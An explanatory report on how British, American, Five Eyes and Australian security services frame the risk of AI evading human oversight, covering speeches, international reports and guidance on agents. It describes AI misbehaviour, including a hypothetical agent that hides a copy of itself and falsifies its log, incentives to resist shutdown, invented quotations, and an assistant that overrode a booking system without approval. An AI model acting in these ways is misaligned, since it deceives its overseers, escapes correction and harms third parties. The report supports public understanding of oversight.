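# How intelligence and security services describe the risk of AI that evades human oversight

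## What do security services mean by AI that evades human oversight?

AI researchers use the term "loss of control" for a situation in which people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system. For most of its history, the idea was discussed mainly by researchers and novelists. On 16 October 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, raised it in his annual public speech on threats to the country, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*. After speaking at length about terrorism, Russia, Iran and China, he said that MI5 also had to look ahead to "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (McCallum, 2025).

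McCallum used "non-human" as a contrast with the human adversaries he had mentioned in the sentence before, when he spoke of a century spent outwitting them. Nearly everything MI5 does assumes that the adversary is a person with a motive, contacts, a phone and places to go, none of which software has. The word doesn't imply that the software is alive or hostile, and McCallum added that AI may never "mean" us harm.

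AI systems can be more or less autonomous. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate on McCallum's warning uses "autonomous" for systems that can make decisions without ongoing human guidance. The most familiar kind is the AI agent. A chatbot answers a question and waits, but an agent given a job, such as repairing a program or booking a trip, plans the steps, opens a browser or a command line, checks the result and carries on until it finishes or gets stuck. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence commissioned by 30 countries and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines agents as doing this "with little to no human oversight". Customers pay for that autonomy in ordinary products such as coding assistants, so autonomy alone can't be what worries the security services.

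The same report defines control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt its behaviour when it acts in unwanted ways. The usual tools for this are activity logs, limits on what the system may open or change, a person who approves actions before they happen (a "human in the loop"), and a way to switch the system off. These tools depend on one another. If an agent falsifies its log, the off switch still works but nobody has a reason to use it, so the agent can evade oversight without resisting shutdown.

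McCallum used the word "may", called the risks potential and future ones, and gave no probability. The next edition of the international survey, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), lists three conditions that would all have to be met: a system capable of undermining control, a tendency to use that capability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity, through access to things that matter and permission to act on them. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find the scenario implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome.

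Sources also disagree about how much control people must lose before the term applies. The 2025 report reserves "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition changes the threshold slightly, to cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording because it excludes anything short of catastrophe. Other writers use the term much more broadly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) records a usage in which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, which would include many chatbots that misbehave. It also describes a scale that runs from "deviation", where the harm is slight and easy to interrupt, through "bounded"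 loss of control, where the harm is severe but people can still end it, to "strict" loss of control, where the harm is severe and persists.

McCallum's word "evade" applies to any point on that scale. An agent that bypasses a filter for ten minutes has evaded oversight, but this is not a loss of control as the two international reports use the term. People who agree on the facts of an incident can still disagree about whether it was a loss of control.

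The worry that AI could escape human control is older than the technology. Alan Turing, the mathematician who broke German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, discussed it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. Turing supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, and reasoned that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. If somebody built such machines, he concluded, "we should have to expect the machines to take control" at some stage. He illustrated this with Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which is an odd choice because, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes, the machines in the novel never take control; Butler's characters destroy them first.

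### The passive and the active route

Turing did not explain how control would pass from people to machines, but the *International AI Safety Report* describes two ways it could happen, only one of which involves a machine resisting people.

On the passive route, people stop exercising control. Suppose a council uses an AI system to rank housing applications, and an officer must approve each decision. In the first month the officers read the files. A year later the queue is longer, the system has usually been right, and they approve a page of decisions at a time without judging each one. The report gives several reasons for this change. The system's decisions may be too opaque, too complex or too fast for anyone to check. People may simply trust it. A company or government in a race with competitors may also delegate more than it otherwise would, because it would fall behind if it kept checking.

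Part of this is what psychologists call automation bias, the habit of relying on automated output without enough scrutiny. The 2026 edition cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. It also cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI support. This matters for oversight because a supervisor who has lost the skill can't catch the error. Both findings concern weaker human checks, which fall far short of a society losing control of its AI systems, and the 2025 report acknowledges that researchers have studied the passive route very little.

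On the active route, the system undermines control through its own behaviour, for example by obscuring what it is doing or making itself difficult to shut down. The report illustrates this with one researcher's example of a machine whose sole goal is to fetch coffee. The machine has an incentive to make itself hard to switch off because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. This incentive does not depend on a survival instinct or malice. Because overseers can interfere with a system's pursuit of its goal, a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal would be better able to achieve it by escaping oversight.

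Some researchers have put this argument into mathematical form, but the report notes that the mathematics has limits. Some of the key mathematical models assume that all the ways a system could generalise from its training are equally likely, which is false. They also rely on an AI system's "goals", which nobody can yet observe directly in a general-purpose model. The coffee argument identifies a possible incentive, but experiments are needed to establish whether real systems respond to it.

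It also doesn't explain why a machine would have the wrong goal. The usual answer is misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims that conflict with what its developers or users intend. This can happen when the people training it reward the wrong thing. In one study that the 2025 report describes, human raters short of time scored an AI system's summaries of texts, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less true, and that included invented quotations. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right. Researchers trained a game-playing system to pick up a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the spot.

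Misalignment can put a system on the active route, but a person can also do so on purpose. The report considers someone who instructs a capable system to resist interference and ignore all later requests, because they want to do harm, want to protect the system, or sincerely believe that humanity ought to hand over to better minds. This case is awkward for a security service because the culprit can't stop the system either.

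### Misuse, accident and action against oversight

Officials tend to sort the dangers of AI into two groups, though three would be clearer. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, refers to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In a ministerial statement of February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, similarly contrasted malicious actors who misuse AI models with risks "from the models themselves" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Both texts put everything other than misuse into one category, which combines the damage a model could do because it is unreliable with the damage it could do by working around the people who supervise it.

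Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. In an accident, the AI fails to do what its developer or user intended but does not act against its overseers, for example when an agent deletes the wrong folder. AI acts against its overseers when it hides what it is doing, disables a monitor or resists correction.

One cyberattack could be any of these. For example, a hospital might discover that something entered its network overnight through a server that nobody had updated, collected staff passwords and left a program running, and that the technical traces point to an AI agent.

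A criminal gang may have directed the AI agent to attack the hospital in order to demand a ransom. That would be misuse, and the attack would end if the police arrested the gang.

Or perhaps a security company was testing a client's defences, mistyped one digit of a network address, and sent the agent to the hospital instead. The agent logs every step and stops as soon as an engineer tells it to. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "cyberattack" only for malicious attempts, so strictly this isn't one, though the hospital's staff would have no way of knowing that.

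For example, a developer might give an AI agent a long research task and limit its computing power. The agent could then break into a hospital's servers to run a copy of itself where the developer's monitoring would not detect it, and omit this from its log. If the developer later ordered the agent to stop, the order would reach only the copy the developer knew about.

The hospital would see the same thing in each case, possibly for days. The evidence that would distinguish the cases is in the gang's messages, the security company's instructions or the developer's records, and in the last case those records are false. The police can investigate a gang without an AI company's help, but they would find it very hard to recognise a runaway agent without it.

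These categories overlap somewhat. A person who orders a system to resist shutdown both misuses it and causes an active loss of control, and misalignment is in a sense a malfunction, since nobody intended it. A workable test, which needs no theory of what the system intends, is whether the behaviour prevents people from monitoring, correcting or stopping the system. Both editions of the international report define the relevant capabilities, including deception, by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious.

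### Who does what in Britain

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (2026) describes MI5 as the domestic security and counterintelligence agency. MI6 gathers intelligence abroad, largely from human sources, whom it also calls agents (unrelated to AI agents). GCHQ intercepts and analyses communications. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations on protecting their networks and helps them when an attack succeeds. The NCSC's remit as "national technical authority for cyber security" extends to AI. Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, reported that McCallum announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre in October 2026, a new body inside MI5 that will write government-wide assessments of threats from AI.

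The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a security service, though its name suggests otherwise and McCallum mentioned it alongside MI5 and GCHQ. It was still a research organisation within that department on 30 November 2026, when it published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Its staff test AI models for dangerous behaviour and do not run informants or tap phones. According to the House of Lords Library, one of its teams designs procedures to prevent AI systems from undermining human control, such as having people audit actions that an AI monitor has flagged, and another funds research into keeping systems aligned with human intentions.

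The UK government launched the AI Security Institute as the AI Safety Institute at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks "with security implications". The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) gives chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples, all of which involve people misusing AI. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and the government said that bias and freedom of speech were outside the institute's remit.

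eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (2025) called this a significant departure from the original mandate. Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change. On loss of control, at least, Kyle's account looks the better one: ten days after Munich his statement to Parliament described the institute as critical to dealing with risks from the models themselves, and the teams on control and alignment were still there when the House of Lords Library wrote its briefing.

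The institute has never had legal power. In January 2025 the government said it intended to put AISI on a statutory footing. In November 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) still described AISI as unable to compel companies to share their models and reliant on the goodwill of the developers whose systems it tests.

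## What have the heads of Britain's services said?

The heads of MI5, GCHQ and MI6 gave four public speeches that bear on AI between October 2025 and December 2026. Ken McCallum of MI5 spoke on 16 October 2025 and again on 13 October 2026. Anne Keast-Butler of GCHQ gave a lecture on 27 May 2026, and Blaise Metreweli of MI6 addressed the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, on 5 December 2026. Over this period, their language about AI acting on its own became more urgent and less hedged, and MI5 announced a unit to assess threats from AI. None of the three gave a probability.

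Speeches like these are hard to interpret because the speakers know more than they can disclose and choose their words for several audiences, including ministers, allied services and adversaries. Stronger wording may mean that the secret assessment has become more pessimistic, or only that the service wants something from its listeners, such as money or cooperation. The public texts don't show which, but they do show what each service was willing to say officially.

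### MI5 in October 2025

McCallum spent most of his 2025 speech on threats that MI5 could count. MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage terrorist plots since the start of 2020. MI5 was investigating 35% more people than a year earlier for state threat activity, which includes spying and sabotage for foreign governments. It had also tracked more than twenty potentially lethal Iran-backed plots in twelve months. He raised AI near the end, calling it "one last risk I can't ignore".

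The passage on AI that might evade control takes up about 150 of the speech's roughly 2,700 words, or a little under 6%. That is far less than he devoted to terrorism and hostile states, but more than half of what he said about AI. He devoted 28 words to the misuse of AI, saying that would-be terrorists were trying to use it for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, and that states were using it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyberattacks. He devoted about three times as many to MI5's own use of AI. Its investigators use it to pick out the one image with a gun in a large collection, or to find a buried phrase in suspects' messages that reveals an assassination plot.

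Most of those 150 words qualify the claim. McCallum hedged three times in one sentence, speaking of "potential future risks" from systems that "may" evade control. He then mentioned the danger of "hype and scare-mongering", said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", and called himself, on the whole, a tech optimist.

He didn't say which scenarios he did have in mind. "Evade" covers anything from a falsified log to a system that nobody can switch off, and his listeners couldn't tell which MI5 was thinking about, or whether it had yet distinguished between them. His description of MI5's task, to "scope out" the risks, suggests that it hadn't.

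He was vague about timing too. He contrasted this "next frontier" with "today's threats" and said that MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute should be thinking now about how to defend the country "in the years ahead". The only reason he gave was that AI capabilities "continue to power ahead". He described no incident, experiment or intelligence report. He announced nothing new on AI beyond the assurance that "We're on the case", though he used the same speech to announce a new centre for dealing with vulnerable young people drawn towards extremist violence.

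Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted the warning in a question to the government, which the House of Lords scheduled for a short debate on 8 January 2026. In its briefing for members, the House of Lords Library took its account of how control might fail from scientific reports, because the speech had none. It also wrote that experts agreed that AI systems could not yet undermine human control. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, had committed the government to very little in December 2025, when he told MPs that many experts took loss of control seriously and that it "warrants close attention".

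### GCHQ in May 2026

In her lecture seven months later, Keast-Butler treated AI mainly as a tool of attack and defence, which is roughly what one would expect from the head of the service responsible for cyber security. The service's practical interest is in how quickly attackers can use AI to find a weakness and how quickly defenders can use it to fix one. Its cyber defence plan reflects the same interest.

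GCHQ may think the risk of AI evading human oversight is real even though its head says little about it. She may doubt the risk, regard it as somebody else's job, or have nothing she can say in public. The two concerns also overlap in practice. A hospital that fixes a weakness in its server keeps out both an AI agent sent by a criminal gang and one that has escaped its developer's monitoring, and the people making the fix needn't know which they face. But a lecture about attackers and defenders doesn't address McCallum's question of what to do when there is no human attacker.

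### MI5 in October 2026

A year after his first warning, McCallum again gave most prominence to hostile states. Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reproduces a Reuters summary of the speech and the questions that followed. The summary starts with Russia, which he called "aggressor number one", then covers Iran, whose operations had led to more than 50 arrests in Britain, and then AI. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that McCallum also said MI5's caseload of state threats had quadrupled in a decade and that it now devoted more resources to them than it had during the Cold War.

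He had become more specific about the misuse of AI. In 2025 he said that terrorists were trying to use it, and in 2026 that MI5 had "caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. The later claim is stronger because it refers to actual cases, although in the passages that Constantin and Reuters quote he doesn't say how many there were or how much the AI helped. He added that AI was producing propaganda tailored to individuals and that AI-enabled drones brought "a new twist".

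Among the misuses of AI, he worried most that terrorists would use it to develop biological weapons, including new pathogens, though this had not happened yet. The closest the 2025 speech came to this was the phrase "weapons research". By putting bioweapons first among the misuses, he shifted the emphasis towards a danger in which a person has a plan and AI makes it easier to carry out. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, whom Constantin quotes from *The Guardian*, thought well-resourced groups and states were the more immediate concern, since AI amplifies existing expertise.

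McCallum first discussed the misuse of AI, then AI as "a risk in itself", in Reuters' paraphrase. He said human history had given people "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are" and could out-think them.

The important word there is "actor", which security officials use for states, groups and people who do things on purpose. In his 2025 speech McCallum used it four times, always about states, and described AI as "systems" that posed "risks". In 2026 he used it for AI, as he had for Russia and Iran. He may have done so out of habit, as people who talk about threats for a living might. But the word fits poorly with his caution a year earlier, when he took care to say that AI may never "mean" us harm.

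In 2026 he said only that people have no experience of a smarter actor, which is true and would be equally true if no such actor ever appeared. He didn't say that one exists, or when one might. The statement is also about ability, whereas his 2025 warning was about behaviour, namely evading oversight. These are separate properties, since a very clever system might do exactly as its operators ask, and a rather limited one might hide a mistake from its monitor. The international survey of AI safety lists three conditions for a loss of control, which are capability, a tendency to use it and an opportunity, and the 2026 statement concerns only capability.

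McCallum offered correspondingly little evidence for this risk. He could point to terrorists whom MI5 had caught when he discussed misuse, but for the smarter actor he cited the lack of any precedent. That is a fair reason to prepare for surprises, but it isn't evidence of how likely they are.

The announcement of the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) was more substantial than anything in 2025. According to Constantin, the centre brings specialists into MI5 from the National Crime Agency, GCHQ's cyber security arm and the AI Security Institute. It is MI5's third such centre, after those for terrorism and state threats, which puts AI beside the service's two main subjects, at least on the organisation chart. In 2025 McCallum had treated hype as a reason to watch his own words, but by 2026 he was saying that the new centre's job was to "separate the bluster from the realities". He told a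 questioner that it would give government "a single version of the truth". The centre also covers misuse of AI, so its creation doesn't show how worried MI5 is about AI acting on its own.

### MI6 in December 2026

Metreweli's speech in Doha covered more than AI. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026* (SIS is the Secret Intelligence Service, commonly known as MI6), Metreweli (2026) described a world of "unpeace" produced by three connected forces: conflict, technology and the erosion of trust. She said technology was accelerating "the pace and scale of every threat" but also had great positive potential.

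She referred to autonomy twice in this description. First, she said people can feel overwhelmed by having to respond to "autonomous systems that never sleep", and may withdraw or dissociate as a result. The weak point here is human stamina, which makes this similar to the passive route to losing control, where people stop checking a machine because they can't keep up with it, even if it doesn't resist them.

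The second time, she said that the world "may face unprecedented danger" if "increasingly available and autonomous tools" are added to the present tensions. The phrase covers both misuse and AI acting alone without separating them, because "tools" implies a user and "autonomous" implies that they may not need one. She didn't explain her description of these tools as "trained in this time of tension", which might plausibly mean either that AI models pick up the hostility of the period from the text they learn from, or that rival states are building them in a hurry and for use against each other.

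Her most striking phrase was "imminent recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is a cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. "Imminent" is the closest thing to a date in any of the four speeches, and it suggests something much sooner than McCallum's "years ahead". It is still vague, and could mean a few months or a few years. Like McCallum's smarter actor, the phrase is about capability, and a laboratory could run such a cycle with people approving every step. The cycle matters for oversight because each round might leave those people less time to understand the new system before it starts work on its successor.

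Metreweli was more exact about the war in Ukraine than about AI, where she used "may". She said that Russia had taken 0.3% of Ukraine that year and had suffered more than 1.6 million casualties since the war began, and that grinding attrition remained the "most likely scenario". So she was willing to say publicly which outcome she thought most likely when she had the sources to support it. The obvious explanation for the difference is that an intelligence service has decades of practice at judging armies and almost none at judging AI research, though she might also have had a judgement on AI that she preferred to keep to herself.

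Metreweli was already interested in human control before she spoke in Doha. In her first public speech as chief, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, Metreweli (2025) said her subject was "human agency", meaning people's capacity to make their own choices. In Doha she called for "rediscovering our agency" and said that this was now urgent. Some of what sounds like alarm about AI is therefore her earlier theme applied to AI, and her remarks do not show that MI6 had learned something dramatic between the two speeches.

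She was speaking to diplomats at a conference on global trust, where she proposed international safeguards. She also said that the adversaries with whom MI6 keeps quiet channels were "often just as concerned by the extraordinary changes in our world". A shared worry is useful to someone who wants rivals to talk, so she had reason to stress how large and how close the danger is, even if she is right about it.

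### What changed in 14 months

| Speech | AI acting on its own | AI misuse and hostile states | Time frame and likelihood | Evidence or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCallum, MI5, 16 October 2025 | "Potential future risks" from systems that may evade control; about 150 of 2,700 words | Terrorism and hostile states fill most of the speech; 28 words on AI misuse | "The years ahead"; no probability | No cases; no new measure on AI |
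| Keast-Butler, GCHQ, 27 May 2026 | Not the main concern | AI mainly as a tool of attack and defence | No probability | Cyber defence plan |
| McCallum, MI5, 13 October 2026 | An actor "smarter than we are" | Russia and Iran; AI in terrorism, propaganda and cyberattacks; bioweapons the greatest worry | No probability | Lack of historical precedent; AI Threat Assessment Centre |
| Metreweli, MI6, 5 December 2026 | "Autonomous systems that never sleep"; "imminent recursive self-improvement" | Russia's war in Ukraine; sabotage, assassination plots and cyberattacks | "Imminent"; no probability | Call for international safeguards |

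The fairest comparison is between McCallum's own speeches, because the occasion and the building were also the same. In the later speech he hedged less, put bioweapons first in his list of misuses and, having earlier promised to think deeply, could point to an organisation with staff. The change from "years ahead" to "imminent" is weaker evidence of a trend, because the phrases came from the heads of different services and described different things. McCallum was referring to the period in which Britain might need new defences, and Metreweli to a development in AI research.

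The lack of a probability is easier to excuse in 2025 than in 2026, because an official who is scoping out a risk can't be expected to put a figure on it. By December 2026 a colleague was calling one of the relevant developments imminent, which already implies a judgement of likelihood. A range, or even a statement that the services disagree, would have told the public more than the word "imminent" does.

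The heads' statements differ partly because their services have different jobs. MI5 has to decide what counts as a threat inside Britain, so McCallum worried about how to classify the risk and set up an assessment unit. GCHQ defends networks. MI6 deals with foreigners, including hostile ones, and Metreweli proposed talking to them.

A fifth speech suggests that concern about AI acting on its own had not spread far across the intelligence community. Lieutenant General Matthew Jones runs Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's own service of nearly 4,000 people. He gave his *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar* (Jones, 2026) on 20 November 2026, five weeks after McCallum spoke and two weeks before Metreweli did. His opening list of threats includes the military build-up in East Asia and hostile operations that fall short of war. It mentions AI once,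 in "the exponential rise in AI driven offensive cyber-attacks", and does not mention AI acting on its own.

Jones described part of his organisation's task as gaining insight into adversaries' capabilities and "their intent to use those against us". This is the classic way to judge a military threat, and it assumes that the adversary has an intent. He also told a story about Operation RYAN, a Soviet effort in the early 1980s to detect preparations for a Western attack. KGB officers in London counted the windows lit late in the evening at the Ministry of Defence, on the theory that officials planning a strike would work late. Jones told it as a joke about a bad indicator. The joke works because everyone now knows what the officials intended. With an AI system, it isn't clear what signs would indicate an intention, or whether the system would have one.

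### How the press reported the speeches

Few people read these speeches in full, so most of the public gets the services' view of AI from news reports, which in 2025 kept little of it. iNFOnews.ca's *MI5 chief says China is a daily threat to UK security* (2025), an Associated Press report, took its headline from a political row over the collapse of a spying case. The prepared speech doesn't describe China that way, so the phrase probably came from the questions afterwards. Further down, the report summarised the passage on autonomous AI as "potential threats from out-of-control AI". McCallum had spoken of systems that may evade control, whereas "out-of-control" suggests they already have. The report kept the word "potential" and went straight on to the line about AI never meaning harm, leaving out the disclaimer about Hollywood.

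A headline distorted the 2026 speech more clearly. McCallum said that AI was "supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders", a remark about one field in which both sides gain. The headline of Egypt Independent's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), a CNN report, applied the verb to threats in general and left out the defenders. CNN wrote more carefully in its opening sentence that the threats "could be" supercharged. McCallum had also already announced a "new era" in nearly the same words the year before.

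Other outlets hardly treated it as a speech about AI. The Associated Press story, which Scripps News published as *MI5 chief says Iran is targeting military sites* (2026), led on Iran. Constantin instead led on the new assessment centre, and the headline paired it with OpenAI's admission to MPs, made the same day, that more incidents of rogue AI might come to light. A reader could easily take the centre for a response to those incidents, but most of McCallum's remarks about AI quoted in the article concern terrorists, hackers and propagandists.

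Commentators also took the speech to be about the misuse of AI. Farah Pandith, a specialist in extremism who assessed it for the Council on Foreign Relations, praised McCallum for recognising the threat of AI "in the hands of bad actors". Her example was an AI-generated newsreader in combat fatigues, created by Islamic State supporters after the 2024 attack on a Russian concert venue, and she thought MI5's new centre was a sensible response to such threats. In *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, Adler (2026) wrote that the speech "read like the script of a spy movie", citing terrorists with drones and AI-assisted bioweapons. McCallum had expected that reaction a year earlier, but to his remarks on autonomous AI, and had therefore distanced himself from Hollywood scenarios.

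News outlets reported two different warnings from Metreweli's speech on the same day. The headline of Arab News' *British spy chief warns of AI’s ‘catastrophic risks’ and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) seems to present AI itself as the source of the danger, but the summary beneath it describes misuse by "rogue actors using AI to target infrastructure". The summary of Euronews' *UK spy chief warns of AI risks and calls for collective action* (2026) instead has her warning that humans must control AI. Euronews also ran the story under a second headline, about "unpeace", that didn't mention AI. These differences are partly excusable because her phrase "autonomous tools" leaves unclear whether the danger lies with the tool or with the person using it.

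## How do services in other countries describe the same risk?

The nearest foreign equivalent to McCallum's 2025 warning is a single sentence, delivered in Washington five months later. On 18 March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, who coordinated the American intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, presented their annual threat assessment to a Senate committee. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) said it would be critical for humans to remain in control of how AI is used and of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

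She mentioned the use of AI and the machines separately, which distinguished misuse from AI acting by itself in a way that Metreweli's later phrase "autonomous tools" did not. But it isn't certain which machines she meant. She turned almost immediately to weapons design, targeting in recent wars and the battlefield. Her sentence also ends with "across all domains", a phrase military planners use for land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Her words could describe a runaway AI agent, but they could equally describe a human adversary's swarm of drones that choose their own targets.

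In the text she prepared for the hearing, Gabbard (2026) used three times the phrase "the IC assesses", which presents a claim as the joint judgement of the intelligence community. At the hearing she used it about thirty times, and reminded viewers that she was conveying the agencies' assessment and not her own opinions. The claims she added it to included the claim that AI is changing the threat landscape. In the prepared text that claim introduced the remark about human control, but at the hearing she made the remark in a separate sentence, without the phrase.

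This may only be a matter of grammar, since agencies assess what is happening or likely to happen, and she was saying what somebody ought to ensure. Still, she gave the senators a recommendation without an estimate, though she gave estimates on other subjects. She said North Korea had "probably" stolen $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and that the number of missiles threatening the United States would grow from about 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

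She also changed the order of topics. The prepared text began with human control, followed by the statement that China aimed to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. At the hearing she began with China, calling it "the most capable competitor", and left out the date. Her one specific example of harm involving AI was a case of misuse in August 2025, when hackers used an AI tool to extort money from governments, health services and religious institutions.

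Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called AI "a major subtheme" of the agencies' written assessment, and singled out its use in combat and its importance for economic competition. Both concern what people and governments do with AI, although a reader who saw only the headline might well think the AI itself was the threat.

### The Five Eyes guidance on AI agents

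On 1 May 2026, six weeks after the hearing, six cyber agencies published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They included the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. The agencies came from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance. According to *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, the 30-page document was the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically about AI agents.

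Not all the agencies that issued the guidance are intelligence services. CISA (2026), which announced it in Washington, is a civilian agency that helps organisations protect their networks, while the NSA also intercepts foreign communications. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre signed the guidance for Britain 26 days before Keast-Butler's lecture on attackers and defenders, so GCHQ's published advice on AI is broader than her lecture suggests.

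The agencies describe fairly mundane harms. A misused or hijacked agent may cause lost productivity, an interrupted service, a privacy breach or a cybersecurity incident. But the agencies also describe risks that arise even when nobody abuses the agent. New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC-NZ, introduces its *Joint Guidance* as covering "risks arising from agentic AI behaviour" as well as threats to the agents. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* attributes "significant security risks" to agents' ability to act autonomously across connected tools, data and environments.

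Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, a summary by a digital policy news service, gives the fullest list of causes. Some are common in office networks, such as insecure third-party tools and software with more access than it needs. Others come from AI safety research, including goal misalignment and "emergent or deceptive behaviour". The agencies say all of them make a compromise (a break-in or similar breach) more likely or more damaging, so they list deception by an agent alongside ordinary security flaws.

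Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agencies would first advise it to ask whether it needs an agent for the job, because removing a pointless process may be less risky than automating it. If it goes ahead, they would advise it to start with low-risk work, perhaps matching invoices to orders, and to give the agent more freedom only as the company's security controls improve.

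It should also limit what the agent can reach. An agent that prepares payments doesn't need to open the payroll or change a supplier's bank details, and without those permissions it can't, whatever it has been told or has worked out for itself. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, another law firm's summary, says that each agent should have a distinct identity, which the system checks continuously. The records then show which actions were the agent's. If it used a clerk's login, they would attribute its actions to the clerk, which might mislead an investigator.

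The agencies recommend that the company log the agent's actions and tool use, and that people approve any irreversible or high-impact action, such as a large transfer to a new account. They also recommend testing the system throughout its life, including by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. In a separate notice in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended live monitoring, with alerts for unauthorised behaviour and a way to interrupt or halt an agent.

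These precautions are mostly standard practice in computer security, and they work even when no one knows why an agent has misbehaved. A thief might hide an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to send money elsewhere, or the agent might change an account number because that was the quickest way to clear an error. In both cases the agent cannot complete the action because it lacks permission, so a company can take this precaution without deciding whether AI systems have goals.

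The safeguards are weaker against an agent that works around its overseers. A log is useful only if the agent can't alter it, so the company would have to store it where the agent has no access. Human approval can also become a habit, as it did for the housing officers. Reserving approval for high-impact actions should help, since people are more likely to read requests when they get three a day than when they get three hundred, but somebody still has to decide in advance which actions count as high-impact.

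The guidance also makes each organisation responsible for the agents it builds or runs. This would do little to help the hospital with a runaway agent on its servers, because the hospital can't limit the permissions of an agent it doesn't know exists. It would have to rely on keeping its own servers secure. The developer could have applied the safeguards, but they would already have failed by the time of the break-in.

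According to Digital Watch, the agencies want organisations to handle the security of AI agents as part of their existing cybersecurity work rather than as a separate discipline. Five months later, MI5 did almost the opposite by setting up a separate centre for threats from AI. The two decisions are compatible, because a company deciding what its software may access has a different problem from a government judging how serious a threat is. But they reflect different ideas of what kind of risk AI is.

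### Australia's two agencies

Australia's services are a useful comparison because they divide their work much as Britain's do. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) intercepts communications and defends networks, as GCHQ does, and the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) does roughly the job of MI5. In 2026 ASD said a lot about AI, while ASIO said very little.

ASD issued a warning on 11 August, the day after ABC News reported a small incident involving an AI assistant. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes how a user had asked the assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

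The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the incident to goal misalignment and to specification gaming, in which an AI system finds a loophole that technically achieves its objective but conflicts with what the user intended. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to keep a human in the loop. Researchers had been describing specification gaming for years, but it is still unusual for a signals intelligence agency to explain it to people who use AI for everyday tasks.

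The known details don't suggest that the assistant hid what it had done or resisted correction. It exceeded its permission to do what it had been asked, which makes this an accident rather than an action against its overseers. On the scale that runs up to "strict" loss of control, it would be at most a "deviation", and ASD didn't claim otherwise. But ASD did use a real event to illustrate how an AI agent can go wrong with no attacker present, which none of the British service heads did in their speeches.

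ASD's head, Abigail Bradshaw, told a summit in Canberra on 14 September that an early warning system for AI threats was "what we are missing at the moment", according to *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. She said Australia had such a system for cyber threats but had not yet formalized one for AI. She wanted intelligence and security agencies to work with AI companies to identify risks early.

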